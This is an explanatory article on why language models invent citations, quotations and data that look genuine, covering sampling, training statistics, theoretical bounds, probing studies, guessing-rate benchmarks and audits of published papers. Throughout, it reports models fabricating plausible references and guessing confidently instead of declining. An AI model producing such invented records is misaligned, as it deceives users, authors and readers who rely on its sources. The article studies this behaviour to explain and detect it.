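# Why fabricated references, quotations and data resemble genuine ones

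## What does a fabricated record share with a real one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes cite papers that do not exist and invent quotations, court citations, identifiers and rows of data. The inventions usually look genuine because the names suit the subject, the numbers fall in the usual range and the format is correct. Some are published. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) roughly estimated that more than 110,000 scholarly publications from 2025 contain invalid references.

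The usual term, hallucination, covers almost any false statement by a model, so this section uses narrower ones. A record is a structured item that points to or reports something in the world, such as a reference, a quotation or a row of data. Its parts are called fields, such as the author, title, journal and year in a reference. A fabrication is a record that a language model produced and that corresponds to nothing real, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

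Morley, in *The fake citation landscape*, took the following example from an article on the website of the publisher Springer. (Morley works for Grounded AI, which sells citation-checking software.)

> Holder, T., et al.: Momentum-space topology in materials. Nat. Commun. 12, 2389 (2021)

Morley could not find the paper in *Nature Communications*, and a wider search found no similar title. Yet each part of the reference is plausible on its own. Tobias Holder is a real physicist who has published in that journal on related topics. Zhang, Holder and colleagues (2019), in *Switchable magnetic bulk photovoltaic effect in the two-dimensional magnet CrI3*, studied how a magnetic crystal can turn light into electric current, and the journal published their paper as article 3783 of volume 10. The title Morley searched for uses the vocabulary of that field, where physicists often describe electrons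 by their momentum instead of their position. It is vaguer than the title of the 2019 paper, which names an effect and a material, but a review article might well have such a title.

The volume and article numbers also fit the journal. *Nature Communications* published volume 12 in 2021. *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2021) is number 4756 in that volume, dated August, so 2389 is well within the range. Morley judges that a specialist would find the combination of author, topic and journal highly plausible. But the fields do not describe a single real article. The journal gives each number in a volume to one article, and number 2389 does not belong to a paper by Holder with this title.

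### Typical fields, false combination

Statisticians describe this difference using the terms marginal distribution and joint distribution. Suppose a library holds only the two genuine articles just described, on crystals and volcanoes. Their records differ in five fields: authors, title, volume, number and year. The marginal distribution of a field is how often each of its values occurs, ignoring the other fields. In this library, volumes 10 and 12 each occur half the time. The joint distribution is how often each combination of values across all the fields occurs. Five fields with two values each allow 32 combinations, and the library contains two of them.

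Someone who picked each field separately from these shelves would write down only genuine values, but 30 of the 32 possible combinations would be false. If they also knew that volume 10 belongs to 2019 and volume 12 to 2021, 16 combinations would remain, 14 of them false. The Holder reference is like one of those 14. It has the right pairing where the same pairing recurs in every reference to the journal from that year, but the wrong one where the pairing is specific to a single article.

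Another invented reference, which Naddaf and Quill annotated field by field, is built the same way. It credits a review of single-session mental-health treatments to Schleider, Abel and Weisz in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published research on such treatments, and Abel and Weisz have published with her. The volume number fits the year, as does the page range for that volume. The DOI, the permanent identifier that a publisher assigns to an article, begins like other DOIs from that journal but doesn't lead to anything.

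Nothing inside a reference proves that a model wrote it. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found similar cases in survey papers about language models and noted that an author working from memory, or reference software with faulty data, could produce some of the same errors. Failing to find a work is also weak evidence that its reference was fabricated. An earlier version of İlter's audit flagged 939 citations as phantoms, but re-examination found that none was fabricated. Many were real works, but software had garbled their identifiers while reading PDF files. The evidence that the Holder paper doesn't exist is stronger, because *Nature Communications* is easy to search and the reference gives an exact place to look.

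### How a model writes a reference

A language model produces a reference the same way as any other text, one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a few characters. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe the loop in *Speech and Language Processing*. The model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. In their simplified example, with a vocabulary of four words, "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

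Each draw depends on everything before it, including the tokens that the model has itself just written. For a record made of tokens w₁ to wₙ, the probabilities multiply:

P(record) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The model therefore has a joint distribution over whole records rather than treating the fields as independent. But this is a distribution over text, and the formula allows nonzero probability for combinations that nobody ever published.

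The Holder reference is a convenient example, assuming a model wrote it. Once the model has written "Holder, T., et al.:", perhaps after a paragraph about condensed matter, words from that branch of physics become likely in the title. The title makes *Nature Communications* a likely journal. The next item after "Nat. Commun. 12," is a number. Unless the model has memorised the number for this article, and here there is none to memorise, many numbers are about equally probable and the model samples one of them. The year is easier to predict, since volume 12 of that journal nearly always goes with 2021. No step in this process requires the model to check whether the paper exists.

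Developers can make the draws less random by lowering a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Lowering the temperature adds no knowledge, so a model that has never stored the right article number will produce the most probable wrong one more often.

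A model's parametric memory is what it can recall from its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) alone, without search or documents. With a search tool, the program can put a genuine record into the text so far, and the model can copy from it. But *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that invented citations persist even in systems with web access. Models also guess when they could stop. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace this habit to next-word training and to tests that reward guessing.

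### Four errors that look alike

People use "fake citation" for at least four different things.

Some records are wholly invented. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 fabricated citations that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and put 66 of them in this class. One credits an article on avatars in virtual environments to "John Smith and Jane Doe". Ansari's definition requires no overlap with any real scholarly work, which would exclude this example because it names a real journal. A better definition requires only that the record not derive from any identifiable work.

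Other records combine plausible details, some taken from real publications, to describe a publication that does not exist. İlter calls these chimeric references. For example, one survey paper cites "ContrastiveMix" as a long conference paper by Lin, Chen and Liu about understanding speech in several languages. A ContrastiveMix paper did appear at the cited conference in the cited year, but it is a short paper by Do, Lee and Hwang about searching documents across languages. Nine of the 13 fabricated references in İlter's re-audit were chimeric.

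Some fabricated references describe a real paper but get a field wrong. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed a reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. In 7,581 of 24,518 responses, the model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these responses and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. When the list was wrong, the model typically gave the correct first author and invented the rest. Other responses paired a real title with a wrong identifier. For example, one model gave the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper.

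Finally, a writer can cite a real and correctly described work for something it does not say. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes nine types of such error. For example, a writer may say that 50% of participants had side effects when the source reports 30%, or extend a finding about Twitter to all social media. People made these errors long before language models. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals by Jergas and Baethge (2015), which estimated that about a quarter of quotations contained some error of this sort.

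The first three overlap, and researchers separate them differently. Morley classes the Holder reference as a source that does not exist at all. By İlter's definition it is a chimera, and by Ansari's scheme it is a partial corruption, because it credits a real author with a paper he did not write. Ansari concedes that the line between total fabrication and partial corruption can be ambiguous. Topaz and colleagues call a response fabricated when its title matches no indexed paper, so pure inventions and chimeras with altered titles fall into one class, which made up 55.4% of all responses.

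Whether a citation counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. One of Ansari's 100 citations gives the correct title of a paper on testing how well models reason, but leaves out two of its authors, adds someone else, and moves it from a 2024 conference to a different one in 2023. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, would label it hallucinated because it applies that label to any reference with errors in two or more fields. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an analysis of citations in computing-education research, would not, because it requires both fabricated details and a careful search that finds no corresponding publication, and a search finds this paper. Hallucination rates from studies with such different rules can't be compared without adjustment.

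### Looking inside the model

A lookup in an index can settle most of these cases, but someone has to read a source to tell whether it was misused. Researchers have also asked whether they can detect the error earlier, in the model's computation. Their method depends on three ideas.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and represents it after each layer as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In real models, this list has thousands of entries. In a toy model where it has only two, the hidden state for "Holder" might be (0.8, −1.3).

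A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden states to test whether they carry a given piece of information, such as whether an author field is wrong. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 2 and 1, the toy state scores 2 × 0.8 − 1.3 = 0.3. If any score above zero counts as wrong, the probe classifies this field as wrong. Researchers train the probe by finding weights that separate known wrong fields from known right ones, then test it on examples not used in training.

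AUROC measures how well such a detector ranks cases. It is the probability that a random positive case, here a wrong field, scores higher than a random negative one. Say two wrong fields score 0.9 and 0.4 and two right ones 0.6 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right field, the wrong one scores higher in three, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.0. (The measure ignores where one sets the threshold, so a high value does not by itself mean few false alarms in use.)

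Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, applied this method to references that an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had written from parametric memory. They trained a separate probe for each field and tested it on research topics that were not in its training data. The AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.92 depending on the field, well above chance. However, a model does not necessarily use a signal when writing just because a probe can extract it, and this model still wrote the false references.

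Can a person or a program tell an invented record from a real one without looking it up, when every field is as ordinary as those in the Holder reference? And does anything in the model differ between the two cases reliably enough to be used as a warning?

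## Why do language models learn the form of a record without its facts?

Training text contains far more evidence about what references look like than about any single publication. A small field might have 500 papers, ten by each of 50 authors, published in 10 journals over 10 years. If the training text cites each paper three times, it contains 1,500 references to them. All 1,500 show the format. On average, each journal appears in 150 of them, each year in 150 and each author in 30, while the full details of each paper appear in only three.

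The 50 authors, 10 journals and 10 years can be combined in 5,000 ways. If no two papers share all three, 500 of those combinations are real. If each value is also equally common, a model that has learned only how common each value is will write a real combination about one time in ten, even though every author, journal and year it writes exists.

Including titles makes the model much less likely to match a real paper by chance. Each of the 500 papers has its own title, so there are now 2.5 million combinations, only 500 of them real. If the model has memorised all 500 titles, it will succeed one time in 5,000, but if it composes a title from words that are common in the field, it will almost never succeed.

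Real models also learn which values go together. When a model has not memorised a paper, it relies on a conditional distribution, which is how often each value occurs given what the model has already written. If each author in the small research field publishes in only two of the ten journals, the odds of naming the right journal depend on how many of these pairings the model has learned.

| What the model has learned | Combinations it chooses among | Share that are real |
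|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of authors, journals and years | 5,000 | 1 in 10 |
| The same, plus each author's two journals | 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Frequencies of authors, journals, years and titles | 2,500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same, plus each author's two journals | 500,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, plus each author's ten titles | 10,000 | 1 in 20 |

Each pairing makes the model right more often but makes the remaining errors harder to notice. A wrong reference from the last row has a real title, its real author and a journal where that author publishes, so only the journal or the year can be wrong.

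### Frequencies first, individuals later

Pretraining favours this fallback. A model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the penalty for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose an author publishes 70% of her papers in journal A and 30% in journal B, and the model cannot tell which journal published a given paper. If it gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61. An even split gives 0.69, and a confident 0.9 for A gives 0.76. Matching the frequencies gives the lowest average penalty. Reference lists hardly ever contain the words "journal unknown", so giving probability to such phrases raises the penalty too.

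In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed the order in which a model learns frequencies and facts. They trained a small, 44-million-parameter model on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and no attribute could be deduced from another. They tested the model with sentences it had not seen about that person, so to answer correctly it had to have learned the fact and not just the wording.

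The researchers compared the model with what they call the no-knowledge baseline, the penalty of an ideal model that has learned how common each value is but nothing about any individual, like the 0.61 in the journal example. The small model reached this baseline very early in training and then stopped improving for a while. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data. The model started to connect names with their attributes only after the plateau. The researchers saw the same order when they changed the model's size, the learning rate and even the architecture.

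The plateau seems to be the time the model needs to learn to use the name to predict the answer. Attention moves information from one token to another. Early in training, when predicting a birthplace, the model attended mostly to words such as "is a native of", which show that a city comes next. Those words are enough for the model to learn how common each city is, but it needs the name to predict the right one. Attention to the name grew during the plateau. When Zucchet and colleagues took attention patterns from a model that had passed the plateau and imposed them on a new model, the new model had no plateau. Similarly, the format of a reference is enough to show that a year comes next, but the model needs the authors and title to know which year.

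Given an unknown name, an ideal model would fall back on the usual frequency of each city. The small model did this at first, but once it began to learn about individuals, it also began to make confident, wrong predictions about people who weren't in its training data. It was still less confident about them than about people who were. So a model may give one university a high probability for an unknown person instead of spreading the probability across many. That university is still a typical one, and the guesses could still follow the usual frequencies across many unknown people.

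The experiments used artificial biographies and a tiny model. In most of them, every person appeared equally often, whereas real text mentions a few papers very often and most papers rarely. When the researchers made some people more common than others, the plateau became shorter because the model learned how to retrieve the answer sooner, but it then learned the rare people more slowly. Adding missing facts afterwards was also difficult, because when the researchers continued training on new people, the model quickly lost much of what it knew about the old ones before it learned much about the new ones.

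### How much must a model invent?

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that for some kinds of fact, even a better learner cannot avoid inventions altogether unless it gives up some accuracy as a predictor. Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as a person's birthday or what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. Arithmetic is not arbitrary in this sense, because its answers follow from rules.

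The proof builds on a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are each the only one of their species in the net. The Good–Turing estimate is a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of everything not yet seen.

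The same reasoning applies to birthdays. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthdays appear exactly once. The singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training statements, is then 20%. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people who are not in the training text.

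A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. A calibrated model has to assign about 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. It cannot tell which date is right for any of these people, so 364 out of every 365 birthdays it gives for them will be wrong. About 19.9% of all the birthdays it writes are therefore invented, even though its training text contained no errors.

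Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound has this form, and it holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. The bound applies to any learning algorithm. It assumes that the documents are independent samples, that each contains at most one arbitrary fact, that none is false, and that all unseen possibilities look equally likely. Kalai and Vempala showed that the bound can hardly be improved. They described a crude algorithm that is almost calibrated and whose hallucination rate does not exceed the singleton rate.

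### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The 2024 theorem did not cover questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) covers both by comparing the task of writing valid text with the task of recognising it.

They divide all plausible strings into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A judge then has to classify test strings as valid or not. Half of the test strings come from the training distribution, which contains only valid text, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the judge if it accepts a string when it gives that string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. For a model without prompts, the result is:

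err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side, err, is the probability that the model writes an error. The term err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is the share of test strings that the model misclassifies when it is used to label them valid or invalid. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it accepts and the total that the training distribution gives to them.

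The model gives every error that the judge accepts a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors the judge accepts cannot exceed the model's chance of writing an accepted error. The judge can also reject valid strings. The total probability of the rejected strings under the training distribution is within δ of their total under the model. The model's total is its chance of writing a rejected error plus its chance of writing a rejected valid string, and this second chance is at most |V|/|E| because the model gives no rejected string a probability above 1/|E|. The two failure rates therefore add up to at most err + |V|/|E| + δ. Their sum also equals 2 · err_iiv, because errors and valid strings each make up half of the test.

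A birthday that the training text never mentions is a good check on the inequality. There is one valid date and there are 364 errors, and no judge can tell them apart better than a coin toss would, so err_iiv is 1/2. The inequality then gives a calibrated model an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also the error rate of picking a date at random.

For whole collections of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues recover the singleton rate. They assume that each question has one right answer, that chance picked it independently of all the others, and that there is only one way to write it. With a probability of at least 99%,

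err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N the number of training examples and min|E_c| the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million birthday statements and a singleton rate of 20%, this comes to 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015, so a calibrated model is wrong at least 18% of the time. They also show that an efficient, calibrated algorithm can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this case. The size of the training set matters a great deal. With 1,000 statements instead of 100 million, the third term is greater than 2 and the bound is useless.

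A model can satisfy the theorem without inventing anything. One that answers "I don't know" to everything never writes an error, and it satisfies the inequality because its δ is very large. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a fixed database and a calculator and otherwise declines. They claim that pretraining pushes a model away from such behaviour. If δ is not zero, rescaling the probabilities of the model's accepted strings could reduce its penalty, so training that works well should leave δ small. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good responses.

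As Kalai and Vempala themselves point out, the theorem also does little to explain invented references, the most notorious kind of fabrication. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on institutional websites and in several indexes. Few references, except those to very recent papers, should therefore occur exactly once in a large training set, so their singleton rate should be low and the bound close to zero. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because they have limited capacity and must store many other things.

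### How often must a paper appear?

If the limit is in what a model manages to store, its accuracy should rise gradually as a paper is repeated in the training text, not jump once the paper has appeared twice. Niimi tested this in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), using citation counts as a stand-in for how often a paper appears, since outsiders cannot inspect the training text. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, 100 records in all, then looked up each one in Google Scholar. A record scored 2 if it was completely correct, 1 if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if the paper did not exist.

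Nineteen records described papers that do not exist. Judging from the average scores, only about 17 were correct in every detail and about 64 were partly wrong. Records above the median of 818 citations scored 1.245 on average, and the rest 0.725. Niimi also measured how closely the 81 records of real papers resembled the true records, by using a language model to convert both into vectors and comparing the vectors' directions. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the citation count (correlation 0.75). It was close to its maximum for papers with more than about 1,000 citations, and the midpoint of the rise, estimated from a fitted curve, was roughly 100 citations.

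The trend fits the idea that a model needs many repetitions to store a reference, but the thresholds are rough. The comparison of average scores appears to include all 100 records, even those for papers that do not exist and so have no citations. If Niimi counted their citations as zero, these records all fell into the low-citation group with a score of 0, which created part of the difference. The correlation avoids this problem because it leaves these records out. However, the similarity measure compares overall meaning, so a wrong page number may barely lower the score, and a score near the maximum does not prove that the model recalled the reference word for word.

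Another weakness is that the model picked the papers itself. Half had more than 800 citations, so the test provides little evidence about the obscure papers that make up most of the literature. The citation counts date from October 2025, 16 months after the model's training data ends. Famous papers also tend to be older and to appear in more tutorials and blog posts, and citation counts cannot separate these influences. A stronger test would use a model whose training data is public and count each paper's mentions in that data.

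### Why not say "I don't know"?

A lack of information doesn't explain why a model makes up an answer instead of declining to give one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, each gave a different title and year, and none was right.

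Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could in principle remove this habit, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models reward it instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than saying "I don't know" would. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine mark answers simply as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

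They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right then gains 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points on average, while one with a 50% chance loses 4, so a model does best if it answers only when it is more than 90% confident. The argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under the usual marking, but not how much of any actual model's guessing results from that marking.

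Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) had already studied the effect of post-training by experiment in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, using Llama 2 7B, a small open model that is now old. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of good answers, and some of these examples ask about things that the model never learned. Kang and colleagues reasoned that because the model cannot work out these answers from what it knows, it can most easily reduce its penalty by learning how common each answer is among the unfamiliar examples. It would then rely on those frequencies when answering unfamiliar questions later.

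To test this, they trained the model on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. Each letter was right equally often among the familiar questions, but they kept only unfamiliar questions whose answer was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's probabilities moved towards 50% for B and 50% for C, whatever the right answer was. When they trained a second model with all four letters equally common among the unfamiliar examples, its probabilities moved towards 25% for each letter.

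The same mechanism can teach a model to abstain. Kang and colleagues trained a model on trivia questions after replacing the answers to the unfamiliar ones with "I don't know". The model answered most familiar questions correctly and responded "I don't know" more often as the questions became less familiar. A second model, trained with just as many "I don't know" answers but not only for unfamiliar questions, did not abstain more on questions that were harder for it.

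Rewards had a similar effect. In another multiple-choice experiment, a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options was worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, and abstained when there was no penalty for doing so. To use these methods, a developer first has to find out what the model does not know. For the trivia questions, Kang and colleagues did this by sampling 12 answers to each question from the original model and counting the wrong ones. The model also needs some internal signal that separates what it knows from what it doesn't in order to abstain appropriately on new questions.

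Current models differ widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has 6,000 factual questions in six subject areas. One of its measures is the percentage of the questions a model did not answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Sol at 55% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%.

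More knowledge does not lead to less guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest guessing rate of these six models, yet only one model from any company, Claude Fable 5.2, answers more of the questions correctly. In an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, guessed only 1% of the time. A low rate alone is not impressive, since a model that declines every question has a guessing rate of zero.

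*Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, September 2026) shows the trade-off between answering more questions correctly and guessing less. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and guessed on 15% of the rest, while GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and guessed on 51% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, Argon would get 7 or 8 wrong and Astra about 19. The firm's overall score penalises wrong answers, and the two models scored almost the same, at 42 and 43. Someone who can easily check the answers may prefer Astra, but Argon is safer for someone who will copy them into a bibliography. Argon's guessing rate fell from 15% to 4% when the firm updated the test in October, so only rates from the same version are comparable.

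These figures come from questions that have a single short answer. A model may get a reference's title and first author right but not its volume or pages, so it would have to abstain on only some fields. Niimi's prompt invited GPT-4.1 to leave a field blank if it was unsure, but most of the records still contained an invented detail.

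## Which features of real references do invented ones reproduce?

A model that doesn't know a field usually writes something anyway. Researchers have studied how closely the results resemble real references by examining published papers and by asking models to write reference lists. Published papers contain invented references that authors accepted, but researchers can rarely tell which model wrote a reference or what the author asked for. In a test, researchers know both, but they request references in ways that few authors would.

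### Inventions in published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest studies of published references, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Zhao and colleagues searched for each reference's title in two large indexes, then searched Google Scholar for the titles they hadn't found. Some real references always fail such a search. The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated that rate as ordinary error and counted only the later excess as invented references.

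By August 2025, when the data end, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which specialises in the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to December, 146,932 invented references entered the four archives in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024. This fits an earlier check, *Evaluating the Integrity of LLM-Generated Citations*, which found only eight fabrications among 127,063 references in papers from 2023. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more invented references (correlation 0.44), which supports the view that language models caused the excess.

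The estimate is probably low. Zhao and colleagues checked only titles, so a real title with false authors passes as genuine. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, even without a record of the work itself, so an invented title counts as real if enough authors copy it.

Most of these inventions get past moderators and journal reviewers. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected contained more of them than accepted papers did, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references still passed moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the apparent inventions remained in the published versions. These figures are weak evidence of how convincing the inventions are, because arXiv's moderators don't systematically check reference lists and many journal reviewers don't either.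 The second figure may also include some obscure but real works, which the preprints' authors had no reason to remove.

### Correct form, missing paper

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, tested 13 models from late 2024 and 2025 on 40 areas of computer science. In each prompt they named a representative paper, required 10, 20 or 30 related references and forbade an empty list, so a model could not decline. They requested 375,440 references and could read 331,809. They counted a reference as invented if its title did not closely match any real one. By this measure, half of the references were invented, with rates ranging from 14% for DeepSeek V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The researchers checked 400 of the supposed inventions by hand and confirmed 392.

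Correct formatting was a poor guide to whether the papers existed. DeepSeek returned a correctly structured list 98% of the time and Grok 4 Fast 99%, but Grok invented 80% of its references. In the field of artificial intelligence, it invented all of them, mostly by combining parts of the example papers in the prompt.

Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, found that a model's references can be well formed and have suitable dates even when few match real works. They gave four models 144 questions and asked for a paragraph with references, without search. With this prompt alone, 23.5% of GPT-4o's references matched a real work. When the prompt also required the references to come from a range of years, typically five years ending in 2025, the share fell to 1.9%. The references remained well formed, and at most 2.6% of any model's references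 fell outside the required years. Some references that failed to match were real. Of 35 uncertain cases that the researchers checked by hand, 16 were fabricated, four were real and 15 remained uncertain.

Reading through the failures, Zhao, Tang and Qian noticed four recurring patterns, although they did not count them:

- a real journal or conference appears with a title it never published;
- surnames from the right field form a group of authors who never wrote such a paper together;
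- the DOI has the right form but leads nowhere, or is missing;
- the title nearly paraphrases that of a real paper.

Invented references usually have errors in several fields at once. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports that all 100 citations Ansari collected had more than one wrong field.

A small audit suggests how common the near-paraphrases are. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and asked six models to fill the gaps with real papers. For each of two models, they then took 100 titles that their software could not match and had a third model search the web for them. For GPT-5.1, 51 titles were garbled versions of real ones, 28 were fabrications, and 21 were exact titles that the software had missed. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and weaker model, 73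 were fabrications and 24 were garbled. A stronger model's mistakes may therefore resemble real papers more closely, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

Of the 30 published fabrications that *Testing Our Foundations* verified by hand, 13 match no known publication and 17 combine a real title with at least some false authors. An audit that checks only titles would accept all 17. One of these references cites pages 974 to 980 of a conference volume in which no paper starts on page 974. Another gives the correct title, conference and DOI of a paper on AI code generation, but credits three prominent researchers who did not write it.

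Even the format occasionally slips. One of the 13 names its author as "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly", with "et al." in the middle of a real researcher's name. (Andrew Luxton-Reilly is one of the people who carried out the audit.)

People produce untraceable references too. Xu and colleagues found a 2022 security conference paper that cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications", supposedly from a conference the year before. They searched that conference's complete proceedings and did not find it. The citing paper appeared months before ChatGPT's release, so a chatbot is an unlikely source.

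### Too famous and too few

In invented references, author names differ from real ones more measurably than the other fields do. Zhao and colleagues estimate the typical traits of inventions statistically, because they never decide whether an individual reference is invented. For example, suppose that 1% of references matched nothing before 2023 and 1.4% match nothing now. Two in seven of the unmatched references are then probably inventions, and the rest are ordinary failures to match. If the authors credited in ordinary failures average 100 publications, and those in all unmatched references average 120, those in the inventions must average 170. The researchers' regression uses this reasoning and adjusts for field and date. It assumes that ordinary failures are still the same sort of reference as before 2023.

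Zhao and colleagues applied the method to author names on arXiv. Authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely than those in real ones to match any researcher's profile. Those who did match a profile had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in real references from the same month and field. They were also more likely to have male names, by 6.4 percentage points on a base of about 84%, though Zhao and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

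Invented references also list fewer authors than real ones and follow the usual author order less closely. In many sciences, a junior researcher who did much of the work is listed first and the senior researcher last. Zhao and colleagues found that the last author had a stronger record than the first less often in invented references than in real ones, by 12 percentage points.

The way people abbreviate references might explain both differences. A reference to "Holder, T., et al." leaves out every author after the first, so a model's training text names first authors much more often than the rest. This would fit Topaz and colleagues' finding that models often name the first author correctly and invent the others, and Chen and colleagues' finding that authors were the least accurate field for every model they tested. Neither study tests this explanation.

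*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) seems to show the same difference in team size. Naser collected 69,557 references from ten models without search, on topics in four academic fields, and looked them up in three indexes. The confirmed references named 2.07 authors on average and 22% of them used "et al.", compared with 1.81 authors and 5% for the unconfirmed ones.

But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because Naser also had the models choose papers from a supplied list. The two prompts that made models rely on memory produced unconfirmed references 55% and 74% of the time, but the overall rate is 42%, so the totals evidently include papers from the list, which came with their authors already written out. The unconfirmed group also includes real papers. Of the unconfirmed references, 58% narrowly missed the threshold for a match, and 71 of the 75 near misses Naser checked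 were real.

### Why are recent references the least reliable?

Xu and colleagues found that references with later dates were more likely to be invented. The invented share rose from 27.6% of references dated 2000 to 98.8% of those dated 2025.

Training cut-offs, the dates at which models' training data end, explain the last part of this rise. The 13 models came out between December 2024 and September 2025, so their training data included few papers from 2025, if any. Without search, almost any 2025 reference they gave had to be invented. But cut-offs cannot explain why references dated 2015 are less reliable than those dated 2005, because every model was trained on text from long after both years.

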